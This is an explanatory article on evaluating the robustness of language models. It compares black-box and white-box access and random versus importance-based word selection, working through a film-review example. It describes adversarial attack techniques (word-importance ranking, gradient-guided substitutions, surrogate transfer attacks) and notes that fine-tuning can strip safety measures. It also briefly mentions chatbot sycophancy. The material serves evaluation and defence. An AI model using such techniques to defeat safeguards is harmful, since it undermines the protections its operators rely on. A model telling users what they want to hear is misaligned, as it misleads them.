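# Black-Box and White-Box Access in Robustness Evaluations of Language Models, and the Effect of Choosing Words at Random

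## What a robustness evaluation has to specify

A language model is a program that takes text as input and returns text or a label for the input. Its robustness is the degree to which its output stays correct when the input changes in ways that shouldn't matter, such as a typing error or a synonym. An evaluator measures robustness by editing inputs with known correct answers, running the model on the edited versions and counting its mistakes. Each edit is called a perturbation.

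Some evaluators do this to study ordinary use, since people misspell words and phrase the same question in many ways. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) was designed to measure how far such variation lowers the scores of commercial and open models. Other evaluators are concerned with an opponent, such as a spammer who wants to get a message past a filter. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) adds that searching for the worst input also helps evaluators judge the risk of accidents, because if a determined opponent cannot make a system fail, chance probably will not either.

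A robustness evaluation has to specify how much access to the model it assumes and how it chooses which words to edit, because both choices strongly affect the result. With black-box access, the evaluator can send inputs and see outputs (a label, text or scores) but nothing inside the model. With white-box access, the evaluator also has the model's weights, which are the numbers it learned in training, and can use anything computed from them. Under random word selection, the evaluator picks the words to edit at random, without regard to their effect on the model.

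The example throughout is an invented film review of 20 words: "The film opens slowly and the middle section drags a little, but the final hour is moving and beautifully acted." The model has to label the review positive or negative, and the correct label is positive. Suppose that for one particular model two of the words, "moving" and "beautifully", are model-critical, meaning that altering either is likely to change this model's output. The other 18 are non-critical.

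### The parts of an evaluation

A threat model states what an attacker wants, knows and may change, and what resources the attacker has. Carlini and colleagues argue that a claim of robustness without a threat model is either impossible to refute or trivially easy to refute, and they ask for one even when the motive for the evaluation has nothing to do with security. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, concludes that success rates are not directly comparable across threat models. For text, *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020), a software library of attacks, divides an attack into a goal, a set of constraints, a transformation that generates candidate edits and a search method that picks among them. *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (2021), a survey, uses the same division. A full evaluation also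 has to specify the task, the access to the model, the budgets and the score.

The task comes with a correct answer, which for the film review is one human label. Open-ended text is harder to judge. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* that human raters may disagree about whether a chatbot's reply is harmful, and that evaluators often use another language model to decide, whose errors then affect the score.

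The attacker's goal may be any wrong answer (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong answer (a targeted attack). These goals are the same when there are only two labels, but they differ when there are more. *destroR* (Ahmed, Shareen and colleagues, 2025) tests Bangla sentiment classifiers with a third label, neutral, and counts any change of label as a success, so its attacks are untargeted. When the perturbations imitate typing errors, there is no attacker, but the evaluator must still say what counts as a failure.

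A robustness evaluation has to describe the attacker's access in more detail than a one-word label gives. A black-box attacker may see the model's confidence in each answer or only the answer, and may have a few calls or many thousands. "Grey-box" usually means anything between black-box and white-box, such as knowing the model's architecture, but usage varies. In *Is BERT Really Robust?*, Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) present TextFooler, an attack that deletes each word in turn and records how the model's confidence changes, and they call it black-box. Ahmed and colleagues rank words by the same leave-one-out test in one of their attacks, but call that attack grey-box. The two attacks have almost the same access to the target, although their labels suggest otherwise.

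The evaluation also has to specify which edits are allowed. It might permit only synonyms, or only misspellings, and might require the edited sentence to stay close in meaning to the original by some automatic measure. This choice can change the result a great deal. In *Searching for a Search Method*, Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020) ran one search procedure against one fine-tuned BERT model on one set of film reviews, varying only the source of the replacement words and the accompanying checks on meaning. The attack succeeded on 20.6% of reviews when the replacements were near neighbours in a space of word vectors, 59.4% when they were synonyms from the dictionary WordNet, and 78.6% when they came from HowNet, another lexical database. They complain that researchers who propose a new search procedure often loosen the allowed edits at the same time, so nobody can tell which change raised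 the success rate.

Within the allowed edits, the evaluator decides which position to edit and, separately, which replacement to put there. For example, the evaluator might edit "moving" rather than "film", and replace it with "touching" rather than "stirring". The evaluator can make either choice at random or based on its effect on the model.

The edit budget is the number or share of words that the evaluator may change. Ahmed and colleagues cap their word-level attack at 20% of the tokens (the words or word fragments that a model processes), which would be about four words of the film review. Romanou and colleagues instead set a probability. In their default setting, each word has a 0.5 chance of receiving a typo, so about ten words of the review would change. TextFooler has no cap. It stops when the label flips or it has no words left to try, and Jin and colleagues then report the share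 of words it changed. Against BERT, on film reviews that also average 20 words, it changed 16.7% of the words, or between three and four per review.

The budget determines how many versions of a sentence can be tested. With five permitted substitutes for every word and no limit on edits, the film review has 6²⁰ − 1 perturbed versions, about 3.7 quadrillion. A limit of four words leaves about 3.2 million, and a limit of two leaves 4,850, few enough that an evaluator could run the model on all of them.

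An evaluation also has to specify a query budget, the number of times the evaluator may call the model for each input, because testing every possible altered input is usually impractical. The budget can determine which attack looks best. On two of the three datasets that Yoo and colleagues used, procedures that rank the words once and then edit them in order did well with few calls, but slower procedures that reconsider every word after each edit overtook them as the budget grew.

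### Scores

Write x for an original input, x′ for its perturbed version, y for the correct answer, f(x) for the model's answer and N for the number of inputs. Two scores are common:

accuracy after perturbation = (number of inputs with f(x′) = y) ÷ N

attack success rate = (number of inputs with f(x) = y and f(x′) ≠ y) ÷ (number of inputs with f(x) = y)

An evaluation that reports an attack success rate has to specify which inputs the rate is calculated over. For their tests in Polish, Chrabąszcz, Lorenc and Seweryn (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs Robustness in Less Resourced Languages with Proxy Models*, count only inputs that the model got right before the attack, and treat a rate above 5% as a sign of a weakness. Some other evaluations don't require the original answer to be right.

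Suppose a model labels 90 of 100 reviews correctly. After perturbation, 18 of those 90 labels are wrong, and 4 of the 10 that were wrong are now right. Accuracy after perturbation is 76%, and the attack success rate is 18 ÷ 90, or 20%. Calculating the success rate from the two accuracies alone gives (90 − 76) ÷ 90, or about 16%, which is too low. This shortcut works only if no wrong answer becomes right. Jin and colleagues report that BERT's accuracy on a sample of 1,000 film reviews fell from 86.0% to 11.5%. If no wrong answer became right, the attack flipped 745 of the 860 correct answers, a success rate of about 87%.

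A robustness evaluation should report accuracy on the unedited inputs alongside either score. When Morris and colleagues trained a small sentiment classifier on TextFooler's output, the classifier's accuracy under that attack rose from 2.23% to 29.63%, but its accuracy on unedited inputs fell from 77.30% to 61.85%.

### Worst-case and average-case robustness

Both scores describe whatever perturbed inputs the evaluator produced. The conclusions they support about the model depend on which of two quantities the evaluator wanted to estimate.

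Worst-case robustness is the fraction of inputs for which the model answers correctly under every allowed edit. Let C(x) be the set of allowed versions of x, including x itself. An input counts toward this fraction if f(x′) = y for all x′ in C(x). Carlini and colleagues write the same idea as the expected value of the largest loss within the budget, where loss is a measure of error. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, their quantity is one minus worst-case robustness.

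Average-case robustness is the probability that the model gives the correct answer, f(x′) = y, when a random input x is changed by a random edit from a stated distribution Q. The evaluation has to specify Q because the same model will generally get different scores under different distributions, such as replacing one word chosen uniformly at random or giving every word an even chance of a typo.

Suppose the budget for the film review is one word, every position is equally likely to be chosen, and, for simplicity, any edit to "moving" or "beautifully" flips the answer while no other edit does. The model stays right in 18 cases out of 20, so its average-case robustness on this review is 90%. Its worst-case robustness is 0 because at least one allowed edit breaks it. If every review in a test set had this structure, the model would score 90% on average-case robustness and 0% on worst-case robustness.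 A second model might withstand every edit on nine reviews in ten and fail under every edit on the tenth, which would give it 90% on both measures. The two models have the same average under random edits, but an attacker could flip the first model's answer on every review and the second's on only one in ten.

The two quantities also differ in how hard they are to measure. A few hundred or a few thousand random draws usually give a good estimate of the average, as Carlini and colleagues note, but sampling does not work for the worst case. Their example is a system that fails once in a billion trials. A million random tests would have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing the failure. Unless evaluators can try every edit, they can only search for one that makes the model fail. If they find one, the model is not robust on that input, but if they don't, the search may just have been weak. Accuracy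 under attack is therefore an upper limit on worst-case robustness, and a weak attack leaves that limit too high.

Some published figures lie between the two definitions. For each group of perturbations, Romanou and colleagues report the type that lowered accuracy most. For word-level changes such as typos and extra spaces, the drop averaged 6.49 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 9.32 for GPT-5, two commercial models from 2025, across six multiple-choice benchmarks. Picking the worst type for a whole benchmark is a milder test than picking the worst edit for each question. If a model answers every unedited question correctly, but misses one tenth of them when typos are added and a different tenth when extra spaces are added, its accuracy is 90% under either type, but it answers only 80% of the questions correctly under both.

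An average-case test can also be severe. In *Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026), random edits that were neutral in meaning substantially harmed performance.

### Two kinds of critical word

Jin and colleagues observed that only some keywords in a sentence strongly affect a classifier's prediction, which is why the film review example has two model-critical words and not twelve. Whether a word is critical depends on the model and the input, so a different classifier might rely on "drags" or "but".

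An answer-critical word is one whose alteration can change the correct answer. Whether a word is answer-critical depends on the meaning of the text and the task, regardless of what the model does. The same word can be critical in both senses, and what the edit tests then depends on the replacement. If "touching" replaces "moving", the review is still positive, and a model that switches to "negative" is wrong. Morris and colleagues show a real case in which a BERT sentiment classifier labelled "Perfect performance by the actor" positive and "Spotless performance by the actor" negative. But if "tedious" replaces "moving" and "badly" replaces "beautifully", the review becomes negative, and a model that switches to "negative" is right.

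A small edit can also change the correct answer. Changing "is" to "isn't" in the film review turns the praise for the final hour into a complaint. A model whose output depends only on "moving" and "beautifully" would still answer "positive", and an evaluator who kept the old label would count this mistake as a success for robustness. Romanou and colleagues guard against this by accepting an edit only if the expected answer stays the same and the information needed to reach it remains.

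### Access and word selection are separate choices

A robustness evaluation has to specify both its access to the model and how it chooses which words to edit, because neither determines the other. Random selection needs no access, since the evaluator can pick positions before running the model. Selection by word importance score, an estimate of how much one word affects the model's output on a given input, is possible with either kind of access. Black-box access is enough to measure how the output changes when a word is removed. White-box access also allows the score to be computed from gradients, which measure how the model's error responds to small changes in its input. Chrabąszcz and colleagues compute the scores on a surrogate, a small model that they can inspect, instead of on the target model.

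An evaluator with white-box access can also choose positions at random. In *How Perturbations Propagate*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) pick positions uniformly at random and then use gradients to find a damaging replacement for each. Published work includes all four combinations of black-box or white-box access with random or targeted positions.

| | Random word selection | Selection by importance |
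|---|---|---|
| Black-box access | Romanou and colleagues put typos in words that chance selects | Jin and colleagues delete each word in turn and rank the words by the change in the model's scores |
| White-box access | Chan and colleagues pick positions by chance and replacements with the help of gradients | Yoo and colleagues, in one of their variants, rank words by the size of the gradient |

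The variant in the last cell mixes the two kinds of access, using gradients to choose the positions and ordinary calls to the model to choose the replacements. If a white-box attack on ranked words does more damage than a black-box attack on random words, the ranking or the better replacements may explain the difference. To isolate the effect of the replacements, Chan and colleagues add a control in which, for every edit their attack makes, they change the same position in another copy of the text to a token drawn at random from the vocabulary.

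## What an evaluator can compute with black-box and with white-box access

Before editing the words that most affect a model's output, an evaluator has to find them, and the method depends on access. With access to the weights, the evaluator can estimate every word's importance from one forward and one backward pass through the network. Without the weights, the evaluator has to change words and observe the output. For the 20-word film review, this takes 21 calls if the model returns scores, and it can take hundreds if the model returns only text that varies from run to run.

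### Levels of access

Some attackers cannot query the target. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers, gives the example of someone who writes malware to get past a victim's classifier but cannot test it on that classifier first. Such an attacker can only prepare the edits on a surrogate model and hope that they also work on the target.

Among models that can be queried, the survey distinguishes those that return only a label, those that return scores for the few most likely labels, and those that return scores for every label. Similarly, a language model may return only text, the probabilities of a few likely next tokens, or the probabilities of all of them. With only a label, an evaluator can compute only whether an edit changes the answer. With scores, the evaluator can also measure how far each edit moved the model towards a mistake,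 and so compare edits that didn't change the answer.

More information does not always produce a stronger attack. Suya and colleagues found only one published attack designed for models that return a few top scores, although many commercial services work this way. They built a second, which did much better than the first as the number of queries grew towards their limit of 100,000. An existing attack that used only the label still beat their new attack at most query budgets.

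Knowing the target's architecture or training data helps the evaluator build or choose a surrogate that behaves like the target, but does not by itself reveal which words the target relies on. How much this knowledge helps depends on how closely the evaluator's data resembles the target's training data and whether the evaluator has enough data to train a decent model.

An evaluator who has the weights can compute gradients and internal activations, and can also do everything a black-box evaluator does, as often as the hardware allows.

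| Access | What the evaluator can compute | Cost of scoring the review's 20 words |
|---|---|---|
| No queries | Importance on a surrogate | No calls to the target |
| Label only | Whether deleting a word flips the label | 21 calls |
| Text that varies between runs | How far a change to a word shifts the spread of outputs | 21 calls, times the number of samples for each version |
| Scores | How far deleting a word lowers the correct label's score | 21 calls |
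| Architecture or training data | Importance on a surrogate that resembles the target more closely | Depends on the surrogate |
| Weights | The gradient at every word | One forward and one backward pass |

### Importance by deletion

Let F_y(X) be the score that the model gives the correct label y for the text X. The evaluator removes word i, queries the model again and takes the fall in that score as the word's importance:

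I(i) = F_y(X) − F_y(X without i)

Suppose the model gives the film review a score of 0.80 for "positive". The scores below are invented.

| Word removed | Score for "positive" | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| moving | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| beautifully | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| but | 0.74 | 0.06 |
| acted | 0.77 | 0.03 |
| film | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| slowly | 0.83 | −0.03 |
| drags | 0.86 | −0.06 |

"Moving" and "beautifully" rank highest. "Drags" has a negative importance because removing it raises the model's score for "positive". The full ranking takes 21 queries, 20 for the shortened reviews and one for the original.

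When deleting a word flips the label, Jin and colleagues add the rise in the new label's score to the word's importance. With two labels whose scores sum to one, this doubles the importance of "moving" to 0.84. The order of the words stays the same, because any deletion that flips the label already lowers the correct label's score more than any deletion that doesn't. With three or more labels, the order can change. Jin and colleagues also drop common function words from the ranking, but only after scoring them. Eight of the review's words are of this kind (three uses of "the", two of "and", and one each of "a", "but" and "is"), so an evaluator who dropped them first would need 13 queries instead of 21.

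Ranking usually accounts for the smaller part of an attack's queries. Jin and colleagues report an average of 166 queries per text against BERT on reviews averaging 20 words, and 1,134 on reviews averaging 215 words. Scoring every word once takes roughly 21 and 216 of these queries, or 13% and 19%. Most of the rest test replacements, and TextFooler considers up to 50 replacements for each word.

Deletion has two weaknesses as a measure of importance. It can miss words that duplicate each other. If a review called the final hour both "moving" and "touching", and either word alone were enough for the model's prediction, removing one would barely change the score, so both would look unimportant. Deletion can also break the grammar, as in "The final hour is and beautifully acted", and some of the fall in the score may come from the broken grammar. Evaluators can reduce this problem by replacing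 the word with a mask or another word, though the measured importance then depends partly on the replacement.

### When the model returns only a label or text

An evaluator who sees only labels can learn much less from the same 21 queries. In the example, removing "moving" or "beautifully" takes the score below 0.5, which flips the label, so this evaluator would still find both words. But if the score had started at 0.95 and the same two deletions had lowered it to 0.53 and 0.60, no single deletion would have flipped the label, and all 20 words would have looked equally unimportant.

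A chatbot's free text has no label to compare, so the evaluator needs another number that falls when the output changes. Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, use the term "scalarizer" for a function that turns output text into such a number. If the model returns token probabilities, they use the average log probability of the original output given the edited input. If it returns only text, they measure how similar the new output is to the original, for instance by comparing embeddings (lists of numbers that represent each text's meaning) or by using a second model to judge whether one text implies the other. A word's importance is then how much the similarity falls when the evaluator changes that word.

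Some text-only measures gave importance scores close to those from log probabilities, depending on the model and the task. This is encouraging for evaluators who have only an ordinary commercial interface. However, an output's similarity to the original doesn't show whether it is correct. A model may completely rephrase a right answer, or change one digit and make it wrong, so a word that ranks as important by similarity may have little effect on the number of mistakes.

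Sampling adds another difficulty. Many language models choose their words partly by chance, so two runs on the same input can differ even if the evaluator changes nothing. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, deal with this by comparing whole sets of answers:

1. Sample many answers to the original input, and measure how similar they are to one another.
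2. Replace one token with a close neighbour, and sample many answers to the altered input.
3. Measure how similar the new answers are to the original ones.
4. Test whether the difference between the two sets of similarities is larger than chance would explain.

The number of calls to the model is the number of samples per version multiplied by the number of versions. Taking 20 samples for the original film review and 20 for each of 20 altered versions requires 420 calls. Trying three neighbours for each word raises the total to 1,220. Testing many words also produces false alarms. At the usual 5% threshold, if 18 words have no effect, about one of them will appear to have an effect on average.

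If the task has a label, the evaluator can instead estimate the score by counting how often the model answers correctly. Suppose the model returns "positive" for the review in 80% of runs, and in 74% of runs after "but" is removed. With 20 runs of each version, the standard error of the difference is about 13 percentage points, so the evaluator cannot detect a fall of six points. Reducing the standard error to two points would take about 880 runs of each version. Twenty runs of each would usually be enough to detect the 42-point fall for "moving". Sampling is therefore a reasonable way to find the few words with large effects, but ranking the rest takes many more runs.

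### Importance from gradients

A language model first converts each token into an embedding, and it computes everything else from these numbers. Let e_i be the embedding of token i and L the model's loss on the correct answer. The gradient g_i is a list of the rates at which L changes as each number in e_i changes. A common importance score is its size:

importance of token i = ‖g_i‖

The evaluator runs the model once to get the loss, then runs one backward pass to get the gradients for all tokens. This takes two passes whether the text has 20 words or 2,000. If the model splits a word into several tokens, the evaluator has to combine the tokens' scores, for example by adding them.

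Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Detect Before You Disambiguate*, apply a version of this to recent open models of 4 to 27 billion parameters to find questions with more than one meaning. They compute the gradient of the log probability of the model's most likely first reply token, so they do not need a correct answer. This takes little compute, but if the reply begins with "The", the scores measure what made the model write "The". Another variant converts the activations of intermediate layers into predictions to see which tokens bring the model close to its final answer. They also tried scores from the model's attention weights, which indicate how much each token draws on the others, but found them less reliable in preliminary experiments.

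Gradients can also help to choose the replacement. If e_new is the embedding of a candidate word, then the first-order estimate of its effect on the loss is

change in loss ≈ (e_new − e_i) · g_i

The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results. Real embeddings contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose "moving" has the embedding (1.0, 0.5) and the gradient (−0.8, 0.3). If "touching" is at (0.9, 0.7), the difference is (−0.1, 0.2) and the estimated change in loss is 0.08 + 0.06 = 0.14. If "stirring" is at (0.6, 0.4), the difference is (−0.4, −0.1) and the estimate is 0.32 − 0.03 = 0.29. The evaluator would therefore try "stirring" first, a choice made before running the model on either sentence.

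*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) used this estimate to choose which single character to change in a news story. To find the best single swap exactly, an evaluator has to run the model on every possible swap. For the film review, that takes 100 runs with five permitted substitutes per word and about 600,000 with a vocabulary of 30,000 words. The estimate takes one forward and one backward pass in either case. To make several edits in sequence, HotFlip keeps the b most promising versions at each step, so r edits take on the order of b × r forward passes and as many backward passes. Testing every swap at each step would multiply the number of forward passes by the length of the text and the size of the alphabet.

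The same formula can approximate the effect of deleting a token. *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (2026) replaces e_new with the embedding of an empty placeholder, so it needs one backward pass instead of N forward passes to estimate this effect for each of N tokens.

The gradient at a word can be large even when every permitted replacement has a small estimated effect on the loss. The gradient's size measures how fast the loss rises in the steepest direction, and there may be no permitted word in that direction. If the step from "moving" to each of its synonyms is at right angles to the gradient, the estimated effect of each replacement is zero, however large the gradient is. An evaluator who intends to use only synonyms should therefore rank positions by the largest estimate among the permitted replacements.

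### Why the estimate can mislead

A gradient describes how the loss responds to very small changes in an embedding, but an evaluator cannot change a word by a very small amount. As Rauba and colleagues point out, the smallest possible step from one token is to its nearest neighbour. The loss may rise at first and then fall along the path from the original token's embedding to the replacement's.

Suppose that the loss along the straight line from "moving" to "stirring" is

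L(t) = 0.22 + 0.5t − 0.6t²

where t = 0 is "moving" and t = 1 is "stirring". The slope at the start is 0.5. A tenth of the way along, the estimated rise is 0.05 and the true rise is 0.044, which is close. But there is no word at that point. At "stirring" itself the estimated rise is 0.5, while the loss has actually fallen by 0.1. The replacement that looked harmful has made the model more confident in the right answer. The error here is the 0.6t² term, which grows with the square of the distance, so a replacement twice as far away has four times the error.

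Wu, Gao and colleagues (2024) ran into this problem in *GlitchMiner*, while searching for tokens that make language models behave erratically. They argue that earlier gradient methods had to test large batches of candidates because their estimates were poor for distant tokens. Their own search considers only the 32 nearest neighbours of the current token, estimates the effect of each, and runs the model on the best eight to get the true values. Staying close makes the estimates more accurate but can exclude a more distant, damaging word. With or without this limit, running the model on a shortlist is useful for catching replacements whose effect the gradient overestimated, though it misses any that were left off the list because their effect was underestimated.

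Ebrahimi and colleagues had much less success with words than with characters. When they required replacements to be close in meaning and have the same part of speech, they could fool a sentiment classifier with one or two swaps on only 41 reviews, or 2% of those it had labelled correctly. They attribute this to the strict requirements, but errors in the estimate may also have contributed. Because they did not try every permitted swap, their result cannot separate the two explanations. Jin and colleagues call the selection of important words "trivial" for anyone who can inspect the gradients. It takes little computation, but the ranking is an approximation that an evaluator should check against real outputs.

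### Ranking on a surrogate

An evaluator who lacks the access or resources to compute importance on the target can compute it on a surrogate. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, did this to find which passages in a long document influenced a model's answer. The target, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, wrote the answer. They then used a smaller model from the same family to measure how much less likely that answer became when they removed each passage. The removals had to affect the answer's likelihood similarly in both models, but the small model didn't have to be able to write the answer itself.

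The surrogate's scores correlated strongly with the target's. Computation falls roughly in proportion to model size, so a surrogate with 8 billion parameters needs about a ninth as much as the target. For better accuracy, Liu and colleagues use the surrogate to discard the passages with low scores, then score the rest on the target. On one set of questions, keeping half the passages retained about 90% of the important ones.

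For the film review, the surrogate would score all 20 words. The evaluator would then query the target six times instead of 21, once with the original review and once with each of the top five words removed. However, the surrogate may depend on different words from the target. If it relies on "drags" and "little" while the target relies on "moving", the shortlist may omit "moving", and the queries to the target will not reveal the mistake. Liu and colleagues had favourable conditions, because they used two models from one family and ranked whole passages. Rankings of single words may not transfer as well between unrelated models.

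Surrogates can also reduce the number of queries in the rest of an attack. In the 2024 conference poster for *SoK*, Suya and colleagues report that an attack on an image classifier always succeeded, needing an average of 2,317 queries without a surrogate and 117 with one. The reduction for text may be quite different, since an image attack can adjust every pixel slightly.

### Testing groups of words

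A black-box evaluator can also save queries by removing several words together. In the simplest version, it removes each half of the text in turn, keeps the half whose removal lowered the score more, and repeats until one word is left. For the film review, the groups would have ten words, then five, then two or three. Reaching "moving" would take nine queries, including the one on the original text, and no word would take more than 11. But this search finds only one word, whereas the 21 deletions rank all of them. If changing that word does not flip the label, the evaluator has to search again.

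This is why halving can end up using more queries than one-by-one deletion. *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms* (Belde, Ramkumar and Rusert, 2025) tested several ways of selecting words on film reviews that average 215 words. Against DistilBERT, a small classifier, successful attacks used an average of 425 queries with one-by-one deletion and 484 with halving. A hybrid method that first looks for the most influential sentence, then switches to single words once the group is small, used 362. All three methods succeeded on 98% or 99% of the reviews.

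Belde and colleagues report an average saving of up to 25.82% over halving, and give the example of a drop from 484 queries to 362. Compared with one-by-one deletion, the saving in this example is about 15%. Against Llama 3, the sentence-based hybrid used between 436 and 459 queries, slightly more than the 430 for one-by-one deletion. Testing words in groups can save queries on long texts, but the gain depends on the model and is often modest.

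It also requires the effect of removing a group to be close to the sum of the effects of removing its parts. Liu and colleagues checked this for paragraphs and the sentences in them, and found a correlation of 0.97. Words in a sentence interact more. In the film review, removing a group containing "drags" and a mildly positive word might have no effect because the two cancel out. Monteiro Paes and colleagues split the text at its natural boundaries, scoring sentences first and then phrases or words within a few of them, which at least avoids cutting a phrase in half.

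### Black-box access as a range of query budgets

Each extra query gives a black-box evaluator more information about the model, so Głuch and Urbanke (2020), in *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks*, treat black-box and white-box access as the two ends of a range. An attacker with no queries knows nothing specific to the model. Unlimited queries would give the attacker its output on every input, which is all a white-box attacker needs.

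They ask how many queries a black-box attacker needs to do at least half as well as the best white-box attacker. If the best white-box attacker could cause errors on 60% of inputs, the black-box attacker must cause them on at least 30%. The black-box attacker has unlimited computing power and knows the task, the data distribution and the learning algorithm, but not the model's training examples. Each query returns one of two labels. After the last query, the attacker must commit to a rule for perturbing every input.

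Their lower bound comes from counting. With q queries there are at most 2^q possible sequences of replies, so the attacker can end up with at most 2^q different rules. Let s be the largest share of the possible trained models against which any single rule does well enough. Then 2^q rules can cover at most a share 2^q × s of the models. To succeed with probability 1 − κ, the attacker needs

q ≥ log₂((1 − κ) ÷ s)

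If no rule works against more than one model in a million, and the attacker must succeed 99% of the time, the attacker needs at least log₂(990,000), or 20, queries when each reply is one of two labels. If each reply is instead a score with 100 possible values, q queries allow 100^q sequences of replies, and the minimum drops to three queries. A practical attack may need far more in either case.

How the minimum number of queries grows depends on the type of model. For a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training example, Głuch and Urbanke prove on an artificial task that the number must grow at least in proportion to the number of training examples for the attacker to come within a fixed fraction of the white-box result. Each region of the space depends on its own examples, so learning about one region barely helps the attacker elsewhere. If the classifier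 instead separates the two classes with a straight line, they expect that the attacker would need only a constant number of queries on the same task, because finding two points on the line is enough to draw the rest. For a simplified model of a small neural network on another artificial task, the minimum grows in proportion to the number of input dimensions.

These results show that the term "black-box" does not specify the query budget, which can determine how close an attack comes to the white-box result. They do not establish what budget an evaluation of a language model needs, because none of the tasks involves text and the perturbations are small movements in a continuous space.

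For a single short text, a black-box evaluator can sometimes learn as much as a white-box evaluator. With five permitted substitutes per word and a budget of one edit, the film review has 100 perturbed versions. A black-box evaluator who queries all of them knows whether any allowed edit breaks the model on that review. Gradients could only have helped the evaluator find the answer sooner. With a budget of four edits, there are usually too many versions to query them all, so the evaluator has to choose which to try.

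## Which access an evaluation should assume

The evaluator and the attacker often have different access to a model. A company that tests its own spam filter can compute gradients on it, while the spammers it worries about may only be able to send messages and see which ones arrive. The attacker's access is part of the threat model and should reflect how people can actually reach the model, whereas the evaluator's access determines which tools the test can use. People arguing about "black-box evaluation" and "white-box evaluation" tend to make mistakes when they confuse the two.

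If a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can mount a white-box attack, so an evaluation that assumes black-box access understates what attackers can do. Meta tested the safety of Llama 2 mainly with black-box attacks, although it released the weights. If a model runs behind a commercial interface, most attackers can only query it, but an evaluator with access to the weights may still learn more.

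Suppose the threat model for the film review allows an attacker 50 queries and two edited words. An evaluator with the weights uses gradients to find replacements for "moving" and "beautifully" that flip the label. This proves that a damaging edit exists within the two-word limit, but not that the attacker would find it. To estimate the attacker's chances, the evaluator has to run a black-box attack limited to 50 queries. Ranking the words by deletion would take 21 queries and leave 29 for testing replacements. An evaluator with the weights can run both tests and report both results.

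An evaluator can also have less access than the attacker. A university researcher testing a closed model can only query it, whereas someone who stole the weights would have far more access. The accuracy the researcher measures is then an upper limit on the model's accuracy under the thief's attack, which could be much lower.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) adds two categories of evaluator access. "Outside-the-box" access covers information about how the developer built and uses the system, such as training data, source code, documentation and internal test results. "De facto white-box" access lets an evaluator run any computation on the weights without being able to copy them. Computing word importance from gradients requires only de facto white-box access.

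### The case for white-box evaluation

Developers release the weights of some models, and other weights leak, as Casper and colleagues note of the image generator Stable Diffusion. Anyone with the weights can change the model as well as its input. Several studies that Casper and colleagues cite found that further training on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid the safety measures in large language models. A developer cannot recall copied weights, so an evaluation that assumed secrecy loses its value once they leak.

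Keeping a commercial model's weights secret protects it less than it seems to. According to Casper and colleagues, some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 were inputs that researchers had optimised on open models and then tried on the closed ones. The researchers needed white-box access only to a surrogate, which anyone can download, so a white-box evaluation can be useful to a model's customers even if few attackers will ever hold its weights.

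Schwinn and colleagues put the point more generally with Kerckhoffs's principle, a rule from cryptography that a system's security should not depend on keeping its design secret. Their reason comes from work on image classifiers, where researchers broke more than 50 published defences with attacks adapted to each one. Many of those defences had made the model hard to analyse without fixing its mistakes. Obscurity does make attacks harder, and a spammer who needs thousands of queries may give up or get caught. But an evaluator can measure that protection directly by stating a query budget and showing how the attack's success rate grows with it.

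Another argument comes from engineering, where builders design a bridge to carry several times its expected load so that it will hold under loads nobody foresaw. Similarly, an evaluator can test a model against attacks stronger than any it will face, including changes to its activations or weights that no ordinary user could make. Some researchers call this generalized adversarial testing. If the model still behaves correctly, ordinary users are less likely to find an input that makes it fail.

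For the film review, such a test would shift the embedding of "moving" in any direction, instead of only to the embeddings of real words. If no shift up to a certain size flips the label, then no replacement word within that distance can flip it either. But a shift that flips the label may lead to a point where there is no word, and then no attacker could use it. Schwinn and colleagues, who regard these threat models mostly as a tool for development, report that critics consider them unrealistic. An evaluator can meet much of the criticism by treating a failure inside the network as a warning and then looking for real text that causes it.

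The evidence for the analogy comes mostly from vision models. Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which vision models that resisted attacks on their activations also resisted attacks on their inputs. It is less certain that this holds for language models. The bridge comparison also assumes that the test applies the full load, but an attack on the activations can miss a damaging shift, just as an attack on the words can miss a damaging word.

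White-box access can also provide evidence that a failure is absent, whereas a black-box search that finds nothing may just have been weak. Casper and colleagues use the example of sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. To test whether a chatbot panders to users' politics, a black-box evaluator has to collect and compare conversations. A white-box evaluator could train a classifier to tell from the model's activations whether a user had claimed to be conservative or liberal. If the classifier failed, that would be stronger evidence against this kind of pandering than any number of harmless conversations. It would not be proof, because the activations might contain the information in a form the classifier missed, and Casper and colleagues describe these methods as imperfect.

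### The case for black-box evaluation

Cen and Alur argue in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) that auditors should have at least black-box access. Their main reason is that queries produce evidence about the specific model that people will use. The training data, the training procedure and the architecture without its weights do not, because each can yield many models that differ in accuracy, fairness and robustness.

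This argument works against an audit that consists only of reading documents. Limiting auditors to queries would need a different justification, because the weights also identify one specific model, as Cen and Alur recognise. In their comparison with cars, a black-box auditor can crash-test the car, while an auditor with the weights can also inspect every part.

One such reason is that the model may be only part of what people use. Suppose the company that runs the film-review classifier puts a spell-checker in front of it. An evaluator who tests the model alone finds that 30 of 100 misspellings flip the label. If the spell-checker repairs 24 of those 30, only 6 flip the label in the deployed system, and customers care about that 6%. Schwinn and colleagues make a similar point about chatbots, whose attackers must get past input filters, output detectors and monitoring of their behaviour.

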